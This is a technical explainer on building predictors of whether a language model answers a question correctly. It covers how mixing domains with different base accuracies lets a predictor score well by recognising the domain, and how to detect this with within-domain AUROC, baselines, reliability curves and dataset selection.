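# Balancing domains and correct-answer rates in mixed training sets for predictors of whether a language model knows an answer

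## What a self-knowledge predictor learns from pooled data

A self-knowledge predictor is a function trained to estimate the probability that a given language model answers a question correctly. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a separate estimate of correctness lets a system withhold a doubtful answer, look the matter up, or pass the question to a person.

Such predictors come in two forms. A question-only predictor takes only the question as input, so it can run before the model answers, while an answer-level predictor also takes one particular answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a question-only predictor of "P(IK)", the probability that "I know", and obtained an answer-level estimate, "P(True)", by prompting the model about its own answers.

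Training data for either form of predictor usually pools several domains. A domain is a group of questions, usually a dataset or a subject, that the builder treats as one unit when balancing. Its base accuracy is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly. When base accuracies differ a lot, a predictor can score well by recognising a question's domain and predicting that domain's base accuracy, while learning little about individual questions. Balancing the data is meant to make this shortcut less effective.

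### How the training set is made

To train a predictor, its builder first asks the model questions with known answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) sampled about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmarks (public test sets) and generated one answer to each, always choosing the model's most probable next word. Kadavath and colleagues generated 30 answers per question, choosing words with some randomness. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The predictor therefore learned a success rate for each question instead of a single yes or no.

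Grading rules affect each domain's base accuracy. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained *Pinocchio*, an answer-level predictor, on responses from seven language models to 20 benchmarks. They matched answers against a key on 15 benchmarks and used another language model as judge on the five that needed a rubric. They counted refusals and empty responses as incorrect, so a domain where the model often declines to answer gets a low base accuracy, even if the model could have answered correctly.

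Grading errors can create a false difference in correct-answer rates between domains. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give an example from ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions. The answer key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics", which is also correct, is marked wrong. A predictor trained on such labels can learn that "field of work" questions tend to fail, a pattern that comes from the answer key. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a related fault in keyword matching. The label depends partly on the answer's surface form, so anything correlated with that form appears to predict correctness. When two language-model judges replaced keyword matching in that study, the share of answers counted as strictly correct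 fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the ranking of the predictors changed.

With labelled cases in hand, the builder fits the predictor. The cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The recipe of Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, is about as simple as a probe gets:

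1. Record the hidden state h at the last token (word fragment) of each question, at one layer of the model.
2. Average the hidden states of the questions the model went on to answer correctly, and separately those of the questions it got wrong.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction w, and take the midpoint μ between the two averages.
4. Score a new question by how far its hidden state lies along that direction: (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.

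The result is a raw score, and turning it into a probability takes another step. Instead of using a probe, the builder can fine-tune a language model to output the judgement itself. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to output one of two tokens, for "incorrect" and "correct", and converted the model's scores z for the two tokens into a probability: exp(z_correct) / (exp(z_correct) + exp(z_incorrect)). Kapoor and colleagues compared the two methods and found that a probe was enough to beat prompting on multiple-choice questions, but that open-ended questions needed fine-tuning, for which about a thousand graded examples were enough.

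### Three measures of a good predictor

Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers that get a probability of 0.7 should be correct. A predictor can have either property without the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The name refers to a plot, but the definition over pairs that Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses is easier to work with. Draw one correct and one incorrect case at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting half:

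AUROC = P(s_correct > s_incorrect) + ½ · P(s_correct = s_incorrect)

Suppose four answers have scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first and third are correct. They form four pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

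To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of calibration, the evaluator sorts cases into bins of similar predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. Suppose ten answers get a predicted probability of 0.8 and six are correct, while ten others get 0.3 and three are correct. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so ECE is 0.1. The choice of bins affects the result. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of cases, while Hayes and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable.

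The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. The four answers above give (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175, and a predictor that always outputs 50% gets 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the Brier score, so it is useful as a single summary, but the score alone doesn't show which of them is responsible.

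### Two domains, no knowledge of any question

Suppose a pool holds 100 questions from domain A, where the model's base accuracy is 90%, and 100 from domain B, where it is 30%. The domain-only baseline gives each question its domain's base accuracy as its prediction and uses no other information.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Baseline's prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
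| Domain B | 30 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Pool | 120 | 80 | | 0.15 |

The baseline's ECE is 0 because exactly 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are correct, as are exactly 30% of those it scores at 0.3. Its Brier score is 0.15, well below the 0.24 that comes from giving every question the pool average of 60%. Pooled AUROC, which is calculated with all domains mixed, uses 120 × 80 = 9,600 correct–incorrect pairs. The baseline correctly ranks the 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs in which the correct case comes from A and the incorrect one from B. It misranks the 30 × 10 = 300 pairs in which the correct case comes from B and the incorrect one from A. The remaining 3,000 pairs are within a single domain and are all ties, which count as half each. Pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125.

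The baseline cannot tell any two questions in A apart. It is still perfectly calibrated on this pool, and its AUROC is not far below the 0.863 that Hayes and colleagues report across their 20 benchmarks. Their predictor does much more than this baseline, as discussed below, but the 0.863 alone does not show it.

A gap as wide as the one between 90% and 30% is realistic. *HalluScan* (2026) reports error rates for compact language models of 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, 74% on the open-ended Natural Questions, and 93% on TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke errors. In conversations with real users, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports error rates by topic from 0% for some clusters to 60% for mathematics and for dates.

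Ordinary training pushes a predictor towards this baseline. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. In the example, always predicting 60% gives an average loss of 0.673 per question, and the domain-only baseline gives 0.468. Recognising the domain thus removes 30% of the loss, and a question's wording usually reveals its domain. Further gains have to come from telling apart questions within a domain, which is harder. A real predictor can learn to do both, so the issue is how much it relies on each.

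Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with an English speaker whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. The English speaker keeps a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each one. When Alice talks, the English speaker can recognise the language by its sound and use her error rate to estimate the chance of a mistake, without understanding a word. Learning the languages would take much longer but give better estimates.

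One experiment tested how much of a predictor's performance could come from learning each domain's correct-answer rate. One version of the training data kept the original correctness labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so the predictor could learn only the relation between question and label. It did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, and clearly worse than a fine-tuned model trained on them. Question content therefore explains much of the performance, but not all of it. The experiment probably overstates the contribution of domain rates, because questions also contain clues that vary within a domain, such as the obscurity of a name.

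Predictors that see the model's answer can use information that isn't in the question. In tests on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that access to the answer raised accuracy by 4% for a predictor trained on one model's record and by 7% for one trained on several models' records. Hayes and colleagues looked at 397 test questions that some of their seven models got right and others got wrong. Their predictor tended to rank the right responses higher, which it could not have done from the question or its domain alone. Predictors that see only the question lack this information, and Kadavath and colleagues remark in a footnote that theirs might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

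A perfect ECE does not rule out this problem. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out, a predictor can ignore part of its input and still be well calibrated, because calibration only requires the right average within each group of cases that receive the same prediction. Statisticians call the resulting error grouping loss, which *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes as the gap between the information available and the information a classifier uses. If the model in the example always gives the same answer to the same question, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the baseline's entire Brier score of 0.15 is grouping loss.

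### Abstention inside one domain, and use in a new one

These predictors are often used for abstention, where the system answers only when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a system using the domain-only baseline answers every question in A and none in B. Accuracy on the answered questions is 90%, compared with 60% for the whole pool, but only because the system skips B.

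Suppose the users ask only about B. With a threshold of 0.5, they get no answers, although the model knows 30 of the 100. With a threshold below 0.3, they get all 100 answers, 70 of them wrong. No other threshold does better, because every question in B has the same score. Seo and colleagues describe a model that is weak in history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A person with the same gaps could sense that they know about Lincoln, but a predictor that has learned only the domain will flag the Lincoln question as unknown along with the other history questions.

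A predictor can get a high pooled AUROC by telling domains apart, even if it does poorly within each one. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* and work on AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks) both report the same pattern with single problems or tasks in place of domains. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that predictors of whether a run would fail had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752, but only 0.498 to 0.542, close to chance, when the comparison was between runs of the same task. The drop may be a different size in question answering, but it is easy to measure by splitting AUROC into within-domain and between-domain parts.

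A new domain causes a different problem because the predictor hasn't learned how often the model is right there, so it has to rely on how closely the questions resemble those it was trained on. Suppose the questions in a new domain C read like those in A, but the model answers only 40% of them correctly. Scores near 0.9 would produce a Brier score of about 0.49, almost twice that of always saying 50%. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem, but with probabilities that were too low. Their predictor, trained only on trivia questions, gave uniformly low probabilities on LAMBADA, a story-completion task, and its Brier score there was 0.431. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data reduced it to 0.108.

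Ranking also gets worse on unseen domains. Seo and colleagues predicted the correctness of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on ParaRel using a small sentence encoder with no access to Llama. The encoder reached an AUROC of 0.826 on familiar domains and 0.576 on unseen ones, while a probe on Llama's own hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The probe led by only 6 points on familiar domains, so most of its apparent skill there was available from the question text. Its lead of about 13 points on unseen domains suggests that the hidden states also held information that transfers better across domains. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on trivia. A classifier on question text did slightly better than their probe on held-out trivia but 4 to 39 points worse on four other datasets. Neither method predicted correctness well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics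 problems.

A predictor trained on pooled data can perform almost as well on benchmarks left out of training as on those included. When Hayes and colleagues left out five benchmarks at a time, AUROC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. These averages do not by themselves show how well the predictor ranks answers within each benchmark, but they are evidence that pooled training does not always produce a lookup table.

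### When base accuracy is worth keeping

Base accuracy is still useful to a predictor if the model really is right 90% of the time in A and 30% in B, and future questions will come from A and B in known proportions. For example, a service that decides which questions to send to a human reviewer should send more of those from B. Hayes and colleagues deliberately give their predictor this kind of information by including the names of the benchmark and the answering model in its input. AUROC is 0.863 with the names and 0.813 without them. They describe the gain from the model's name as slight, so the benchmark's name probably accounts for most of the difference. They also warn that performance may suffer where those names are unknown.

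Whether and how strongly to balance the training set therefore depends on how the predictor will be used. The review service benefits from the fall in Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. A history tutor built on the same model does not, because all its students' questions come from one domain.

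## Measuring how much of the score comes from recognising the domain

Before balancing the training set, the builder should find out how much of the predictor's score comes from recognising domains. Most of the checks need only a score, a correctness label and a domain name for each test case, but a few require training an extra predictor. The results help the builder decide whether balancing is worth trying and provide a baseline for measuring its effect.

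### Counting correct and incorrect cases

The builder first tabulates the correct and incorrect cases in each domain, using a test set that shares no questions with the training set. Near-copies of a question in both sets would inflate every later figure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) attributes inflated results in an earlier paper partly to a random split that put some of the several rows from each source item in the training set and others in the test set.

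The table can also reveal base accuracies that have little to do with knowledge. Kirin limited a small reasoning model to 224 tokens per answer on GSM8K, and 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. The two percentages have different denominators, but Kirin concludes that many of the original labels reflected the token limit. Balancing such a domain would compensate for a setting that the builder could change instead.

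### Splitting AUROC by pairs

AUROC is an average over correct–incorrect pairs. Every pair either lies in one domain or spans two, so the overall average is a weighted average of the averages for these two kinds of pair:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-domain AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-domain AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs that lie in one domain. If domain d has c_d correct and m_d incorrect cases, then

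λ = Σ c_d·m_d / (Σ c_d × Σ m_d)

In the two-domain example, 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 of the 9,600 pairs have both members in the same domain, so λ = 0.3125. The domain-only baseline ties on all of these pairs, which gives a within-domain AUROC of 0.5. It ranks 6,300 of the other 6,600 pairs correctly, for a cross-domain AUROC of 0.9545. The weighted average is 0.3125 × 0.5 + 0.6875 × 0.9545 = 0.8125, as before.

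One predictor might rank 70% of pairs correctly, whether or not the two cases share a domain. Another might rank 70% of pairs correctly within each domain and also use the domains' base accuracies, as the baseline does.

| Predictor | Within-domain AUROC | Between-domain AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-only baseline | 0.50 | 0.9545 | 0.8125 |
| Same skill on all pairs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
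| Both kinds of skill | 0.70 | 0.9545 | 0.875 |

Of the predictors in the first two rows, the baseline has the higher pooled AUROC, but only the other can help a history tutor decide which questions to answer. A predictor with a within-domain AUROC of 0.70 needs a between-domain AUROC of about 0.864 to match the baseline's pooled AUROC.

Balancing might also produce a result like the middle row. If correct cases have the same score distribution in every domain, and so do incorrect cases, the within-domain and between-domain figures are equal. Successful balancing can therefore lower pooled AUROC.

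Adding domains makes pooled AUROC even less sensitive to skill within them. For K domains of equal size, the formula for λ reduces to

λ = (1/K) × (1 − V / (p̄(1 − p̄)))

where p̄ is the average base accuracy and V is the variance of base accuracy across domains. With twenty equal domains, λ cannot exceed 5%. If ten of them had a base accuracy of 90% and ten had 30%, λ would be about 3%, and raising within-domain AUROC from 0.5 to 0.7 with the between-domain figure fixed would add only 0.006 to the pooled figure. In practice, better ranking within domains usually improves some comparisons between them too, so the real gain would be larger. Still, a builder who watches only pooled AUROC could easily miss it.

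### Weights and sampling noise

The identity requires weighting each domain's AUROC by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, which favours large domains and those with a base accuracy near 50%. A plain average over domains is also useful because it describes performance in a typical domain. If AUROC were 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, the plain average would be 0.70 and the pair-weighted average 0.66. A domain where the model is always right or always wrong has no correct–incorrect pairs, so neither average includes it.

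Small domains make these figures noisy. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives a formula for the standard deviation that the pair-weighted figure would have if the scores carried no information within groups:

σ = √(Σ c_d·m_d·(c_d + m_d + 1) / 12) / Σ c_d·m_d

For the two domains of 100 questions each, σ is about 0.053, so a within-domain AUROC below roughly 0.60 is compatible with chance. Domain A alone has ten incorrect cases and a σ of nearly 0.10. The formula assumes that cases are independent, but several answers to the same question are not. Bulut and Kirin therefore resample whole questions when they compute confidence intervals, and a builder with repeated answers should do the same.

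### What happens when the group is a single problem

The derivation works for any grouping, whether by dataset, subject, question template or single question. The most detailed recent evidence comes from studies that group by problem, because they test whether a predictor can tell a successful from a failed attempt at the same problem.

Bulut used 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each with 256 recorded solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. A probe used the hidden states over the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. On eight solutions per problem, its pooled AUROC was 0.849. For the comparison within problems, Bulut used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it remained indistinguishable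 from chance at nine later positions up to 512 tokens. The two figures come from different subsets, but the 22 problems account for 94% of all failures, so the choice of subset probably does not explain the gap.

An average AUROC near 0.5 can hide exceptions. When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each problem, three of the 22 showed a clear signal, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. Anyone grouping by domain should likewise check each domain's AUROC as well as the average.

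For AI agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that more than 99.93% of correct–incorrect pairs compare different tasks or different models. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent, a baseline that gave every run the failure rate of its task and model had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and, by construction, 0.5 within a task. As in the two-domain example, the order reversed within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of the run had a lower pooled AUROC, 0.686, but a slightly higher within-task AUROC, 0.543. Among runs still in progress after twenty turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.653.

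The pattern also appears without a trained predictor. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested scores that summarise how strongly a model favours its most probable next tokens, using five reasoning models, two mathematics competitions and a science test. One score, the average gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, had an AUROC of 0.583 on pairs from the same question, 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.799 pooled. Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total on average, so the pooled figure almost equals the different-question one. Weighting every question equally, instead of every pair, raised the same-question figure to 0.615.

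Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a similar gap for programs written by two language models. They trained predictors on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on another. AUROC for predicting whether a program passed its tests was 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled across problems, but 0.58 to 0.64 between programs for the same problem. They attribute the difference to the predictors ranking problems by how often the model solves them.

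However, a probe that does no better than simple baselines across a pool of questions may still have learned more than question difficulty, so that result should not end the investigation. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic questions. Across 1,164 questions, the probe predicted correctness about as well as token probabilities combined with simple features of the question. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe gave the correct one the higher score 74% of the time. This test used only 73 pairs, and a similar one on GSM8K was inconclusive.

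### Choosing the group for each kind of predictor

A question-only predictor gives the same score to every answer to a question, so its within-question AUROC is always exactly 0.5. The studies of repeated attempts are therefore not evidence against it. Its task is to distinguish between questions, and the useful comparison is between questions in the same domain. All of Bulut's problems come from one benchmark. An AUROC of 0.849 on them might mean that a question-only predictor works well, but it is weak evidence that a monitor can detect a failing attempt.

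With both questions and domains in the data, the builder can divide the pairs three ways:

- Pairs of answers to the same question test whether an answer-level predictor uses the answer. A question-only predictor ties on all of them.
- Pairs from different questions in one domain test whether either kind of predictor can distinguish questions without help from the domain.
- Pairs from different domains mix that ability with knowledge of base accuracy.

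The identity extends to three terms, each weighted by its share of pairs. Data with one answer per question have no same-question pairs. When there are 30 answers per question, as in the data of Kadavath and colleagues, it is cleaner to exclude same-question pairs when testing a question-only predictor, because their ties pull the within-domain figure towards 0.5. This effect is small for a domain with hundreds of questions, but not for one with ten.

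Randomness in the model's answers also limits how well a question-only predictor can do. If the model has the same 50% chance of success on every question in a domain, no question-only predictor can have an expected AUROC above 0.5 there. A low AUROC in one domain may therefore be due to the domain rather than a poor predictor. Sampling several answers to each question shows how much success rates vary across the domain, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

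Datasets can be too coarse as groups, since a predictor could get a good AUROC within MMLU by recognising its subjects. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with finer groups, such as subjects or question templates. If AUROC falls from 0.75 within datasets to 0.58 within subjects, most of the apparent skill came from recognising subjects. But very fine groups have few pairs, so a drop may also be noise.

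If the data come from several answering models, a predictor could also recognise which model wrote an answer and rely on that model's overall accuracy. Treating each combination of model and domain as a separate group removes this advantage as well as the one from recognising the domain. In one collection of runs from 17 models, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that model identity alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.826 for task metadata. Differences between tasks mattered far more than differences between models in that collection, but the opposite could be true in another.

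### Domain-only, metadata-only and text-only baselines

Splitting AUROC shows where a predictor ranks cases well, and baselines show how much of that performance simpler information could achieve. The builder should evaluate every baseline on the same test cases as the predictor, both pooled and within domains.

For the domain-only baseline, base accuracies should come from the training set. Computing them on the test set, leaving out the case under evaluation, creates an artefact. In domain A, a correct case would get 89/99, or 0.899, and an incorrect case 90/99, or 0.909. Every incorrect case would then rank above every correct one from the same domain, so within-domain AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5. In the two-domain example, pooled AUROC would fall from 0.8125 to 0.656, and a weak predictor would seem to beat the baseline by a wide margin. Bulut points out the same effect in success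 rates for single problems, where the within-problem AUROC of a leave-one-out score is always 0.

When λ is tiny, the artefact matters less and leave-one-out rates can be informative. Bulut scored each of the MATH solutions by the success rate of the other 255 solutions to its problem and got a pooled AUROC of 0.981. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the equivalent figure was 0.873, even though for 92% of the problems the rate came from just one other attempt. Published AUROCs for probes on hidden states are between 0.79 and 0.95 in comparable settings, so a score that never uses the solution can do about as well.

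A metadata-only baseline uses information available before the model answers, such as topic, difficulty level, format and question length. In the collection with 17 models, the baseline used a difficulty tier and a domain label, which the benchmark's creators had assigned independently of the runs. It beat a predictor that used the run itself by 0.134 in pooled AUROC. Bulut's version included the human difficulty rating, the topic, five counts from the problem text and the name of the answering model. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85, but the test covered only 33 runs, and the 95% interval for the gain (−0.054 to 0.167) includes zero.

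The text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the wording of the question, without the answering model's hidden states. A simple version counts words, and a stronger one uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Kapoor and colleagues found that classifiers on two kinds of sentence embedding performed about as well as a probe on the answering model's hidden states in open-ended MMLU. This suggests that the probe relied mostly on information available from the text alone. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than the probe or the embedding classifiers.

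A text-only baseline can score well by recognising domains or by using clues in the wording about how hard individual questions are, so a strong baseline doesn't prove that the predictor relies on domains. The baseline's within-domain score distinguishes the two explanations. If it scores 0.80 pooled and 0.52 within domains, it has mostly learned to recognise domains. If the within-domain score is instead 0.72, the wording also helps predict which questions within a domain are hard, and balancing should leave much of the baseline's skill intact.

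Probes on hidden states can rely on recognising the domain, just as text classifiers can. In recordings from two coding agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that a probe could identify the software project from the hidden states with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

Comparing a predictor with one baseline at a time can still overstate what the predictor adds, because several weak baselines may be strong together. To address this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of information: the identity of the answer, its surface form, its text, token scores together with agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. They used another classifier to combine the outputs, then added the output of a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC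 on the same test folds.

The gain from hidden states was about 0.004 when models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the recall task, an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue. For one model, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, so the hidden states could add almost nothing. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so a classifier could score well by remembering them. Any answer-level predictor can use a similar shortcut when answers recur across a dataset.

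### Training on swapped answers

The builder can also test how much an answer-level predictor depends on the answer by repeating Kapoor and colleagues' swapped-answer control, which trains the predictor on incorrect answers while keeping the original labels.

The gap in score between the control predictor and the ordinary fine-tuned model may overstate what the fine-tuned model learned from the answers. A predictor trained only on wrong answers may do worse on real answers because they are unfamiliar. Training a question-only predictor on the same labels avoids this mismatch between training and test answers.

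Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained a larger share of science and humanities questions than MMLU does, and almost no social science questions. Even so, the fine-tuned predictors performed similarly across MMLU's broad subject categories. A predictor that had only memorised success rates for its training subjects should have done worse on social science. This evidence is limited, though, because each category contains many subjects, and a predictor could raise its AUROC by distinguishing between them.

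The builder can separate base accuracy from the difficulty of individual questions by comparing the within-domain AUROC of three predictors: the domain-only baseline, the question-only or swapped-answer predictor, and the full predictor. The swapped-answer control alone does not separate them. The baseline's AUROC is 0.5. Any increase from the baseline to the second predictor comes from differences between questions, and any further increase to the full predictor comes from the answer. For example, AUROCs of 0.5, 0.62 and 0.74 would show that questions and answers contribute about equally. AUROCs of 0.5, 0.51 and 0.52 would mean that the full predictor detects little beyond the domain, even if its pooled AUROC is 0.85.

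A complementary control is to shuffle the training labels within each domain. This preserves each domain's correct-answer rate but removes the link between individual questions and their labels. A predictor trained on the shuffled labels shows how well the architecture can exploit domains alone. Its within-domain AUROC on held-out questions should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure points to an error in the data split or the evaluation.

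### Reliability curves for each domain

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their values, so the builder also needs a reliability curve for every domain. The curve plots the share of correct cases in each bin against the bin's average predicted probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points above it mean the predictions are too low.

Calibration errors in different domains can cancel in a pooled curve. If a predictor gives every question in the two-domain example a probability of 0.6, its pooled curve is a single point on the diagonal, because 60% of all answers are correct, and its pooled ECE is 0. Separate curves show that the prediction is 30 points too low in domain A, where 90% of answers are correct, and 30 points too high in domain B, where 30% are correct.

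The domain-only baseline also has a single point for each domain, but its points lie on the diagonal. A real predictor that relies on domains will have scores that cluster tightly around each domain's base accuracy, so every curve should be accompanied by a histogram of scores.

A curve can also be spread out but flat. If a predictor's scores in B range from 0.1 to 0.6 but about 30% of answers are correct in every bin, the variation in its scores is noise. A rising curve that lies consistently above or below the diagonal is more encouraging, because the predictor is ranking questions and is mainly wrong about the domain's base accuracy.

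Domains with few cases need wide bins. With 100 cases in ten equal bins, a bin where half the answers are correct has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Using five bins reduces this to about 11 points, which is still large enough to make the curve irregular by chance.

The Brier score gives a numerical check to go with the curves. Always predicting a domain's base accuracy p gives a score of p(1 − p), or 0.09 in A and 0.21 in B. A predictor that scores 0.12 in A is worse than this constant prediction, even though 0.12 is lower than the baseline's pooled score of 0.15. A predictor can also rank better without improving its Brier score. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, adding information from the current run to a task's past failure rate raised pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, while the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

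### Warning signs

| Sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A domain's base accuracy changes sharply with the token limit or grading method | The labels partly reflect the test set-up. Fix that before balancing. |
| Pooled AUROC is high, but within-domain AUROC is near 0.5 | The predictor mostly recognises domains. |
| Pooled AUROC is below the domain-only baseline, but within-domain AUROC is well above 0.5 | The predictor distinguishes questions but makes little use of base accuracy. |
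| AUROC is good within datasets and poor within subjects or templates | The predictor recognises groups smaller than the chosen domains, or the smaller groups have too few pairs for a stable estimate. |
| The domain-only baseline has a within-domain AUROC below 0.5 | Its base accuracies probably come from leave-one-out rates on the test set. |
| A text-only baseline matches a probe within domains | The probe adds little to what the question's wording already reveals. |
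| An answer-level predictor does no better than a question-only one | It makes little use of the answer. |
| The pooled reliability curve is on the diagonal, but the domain curves are above and below it | Calibration errors in different domains cancel out. |
| Each domain's scores cluster tightly around its base accuracy | The probabilities are right on average but barely distinguish questions. |
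| A domain's Brier score is above p(1 − p) | In that domain, always predicting the base accuracy would work better. |

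## Choosing datasets by how often the model answers them correctly

If a predictor mostly recognises domains, the simplest remedy is to change which datasets go into the training set. To choose them, the builder needs to know how often the language model answers each candidate dataset's questions correctly, so the model first has to answer a sample of questions from each one.

### Few cases of one label

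A predictor learns from the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, and a dataset on which the model's accuracy is near 0% or 100% has few examples of one kind. If the model answers 97% of 1,000 questions correctly, the predictor has only 30 incorrect answers to learn from.

The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues makes the cost easy to calculate. Its direction is the difference between the averages for correct and incorrect cases, and an average over few cases is noisy. Suppose n questions give c correct and m incorrect cases, the base accuracy is p, and the hidden states vary about equally in both groups. The variance of the difference is then proportional to

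1/c + 1/m = 1 / (n × p(1 − p))

A dataset therefore needs 1 / (4p(1 − p)) times as many questions as one at 50% to give an equally precise direction.

| Base accuracy | Questions needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% or 80% | 1.6 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.8 |
| 5% or 95% | 5.3 |
| 3% or 97% | 8.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 25 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets with mid-range correct-answer rates to estimate both averages accurately. Their probes did as well with 2,560 TriviaQA questions as with all 48,540. If the model answered about half of those 2,560 correctly, a dataset it answered correctly 97% of the time would need around 22,000 questions for the same precision. Other kinds of predictor do not follow the formula exactly, but such a dataset would also give them few wrong answers to learn from.

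Grading errors affect the rarer label most. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. If the model gets 97% of 1,000 answers right, the grader adds about 10 false cases to the 30 real errors, so about a quarter of the "incorrect" class is mislabeled. If the model gets 60% right, the grader adds 6 false cases to 400 real errors, and about 1.5% of the class is mislabeled. An error rate of 1% is realistic. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) checked 1,000 labels from a language-model judge and agreed with 99% of them.

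Errors can also cluster in one answer format. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that some correct answers were labeled incorrect and that the grader could not parse some answers. Problems whose reference answer was yes, no or a letter accounted for 47% of the smaller model's incorrect solutions, so a fault in grading that format could affect many of the solutions labeled incorrect.

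Lucky guesses cause a similar problem when accuracy is low. A model with accuracy p that guesses blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer knows (p − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. At 40% accuracy, it knows 20% of the answers, so half of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the question predicts which guesses will be right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice datasets for this reason. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro removed the options from two benchmarks and asked for free-form answers instead.

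### Base accuracy depends on the model

Incorrect answers have become scarcer as models have improved. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports an accuracy of 78.8% on MMLU for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Hayes and colleagues consider MMLU too easy to be useful because strong models now exceed 85%. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the answers strong reasoning models reach partway through a problem are also correct.

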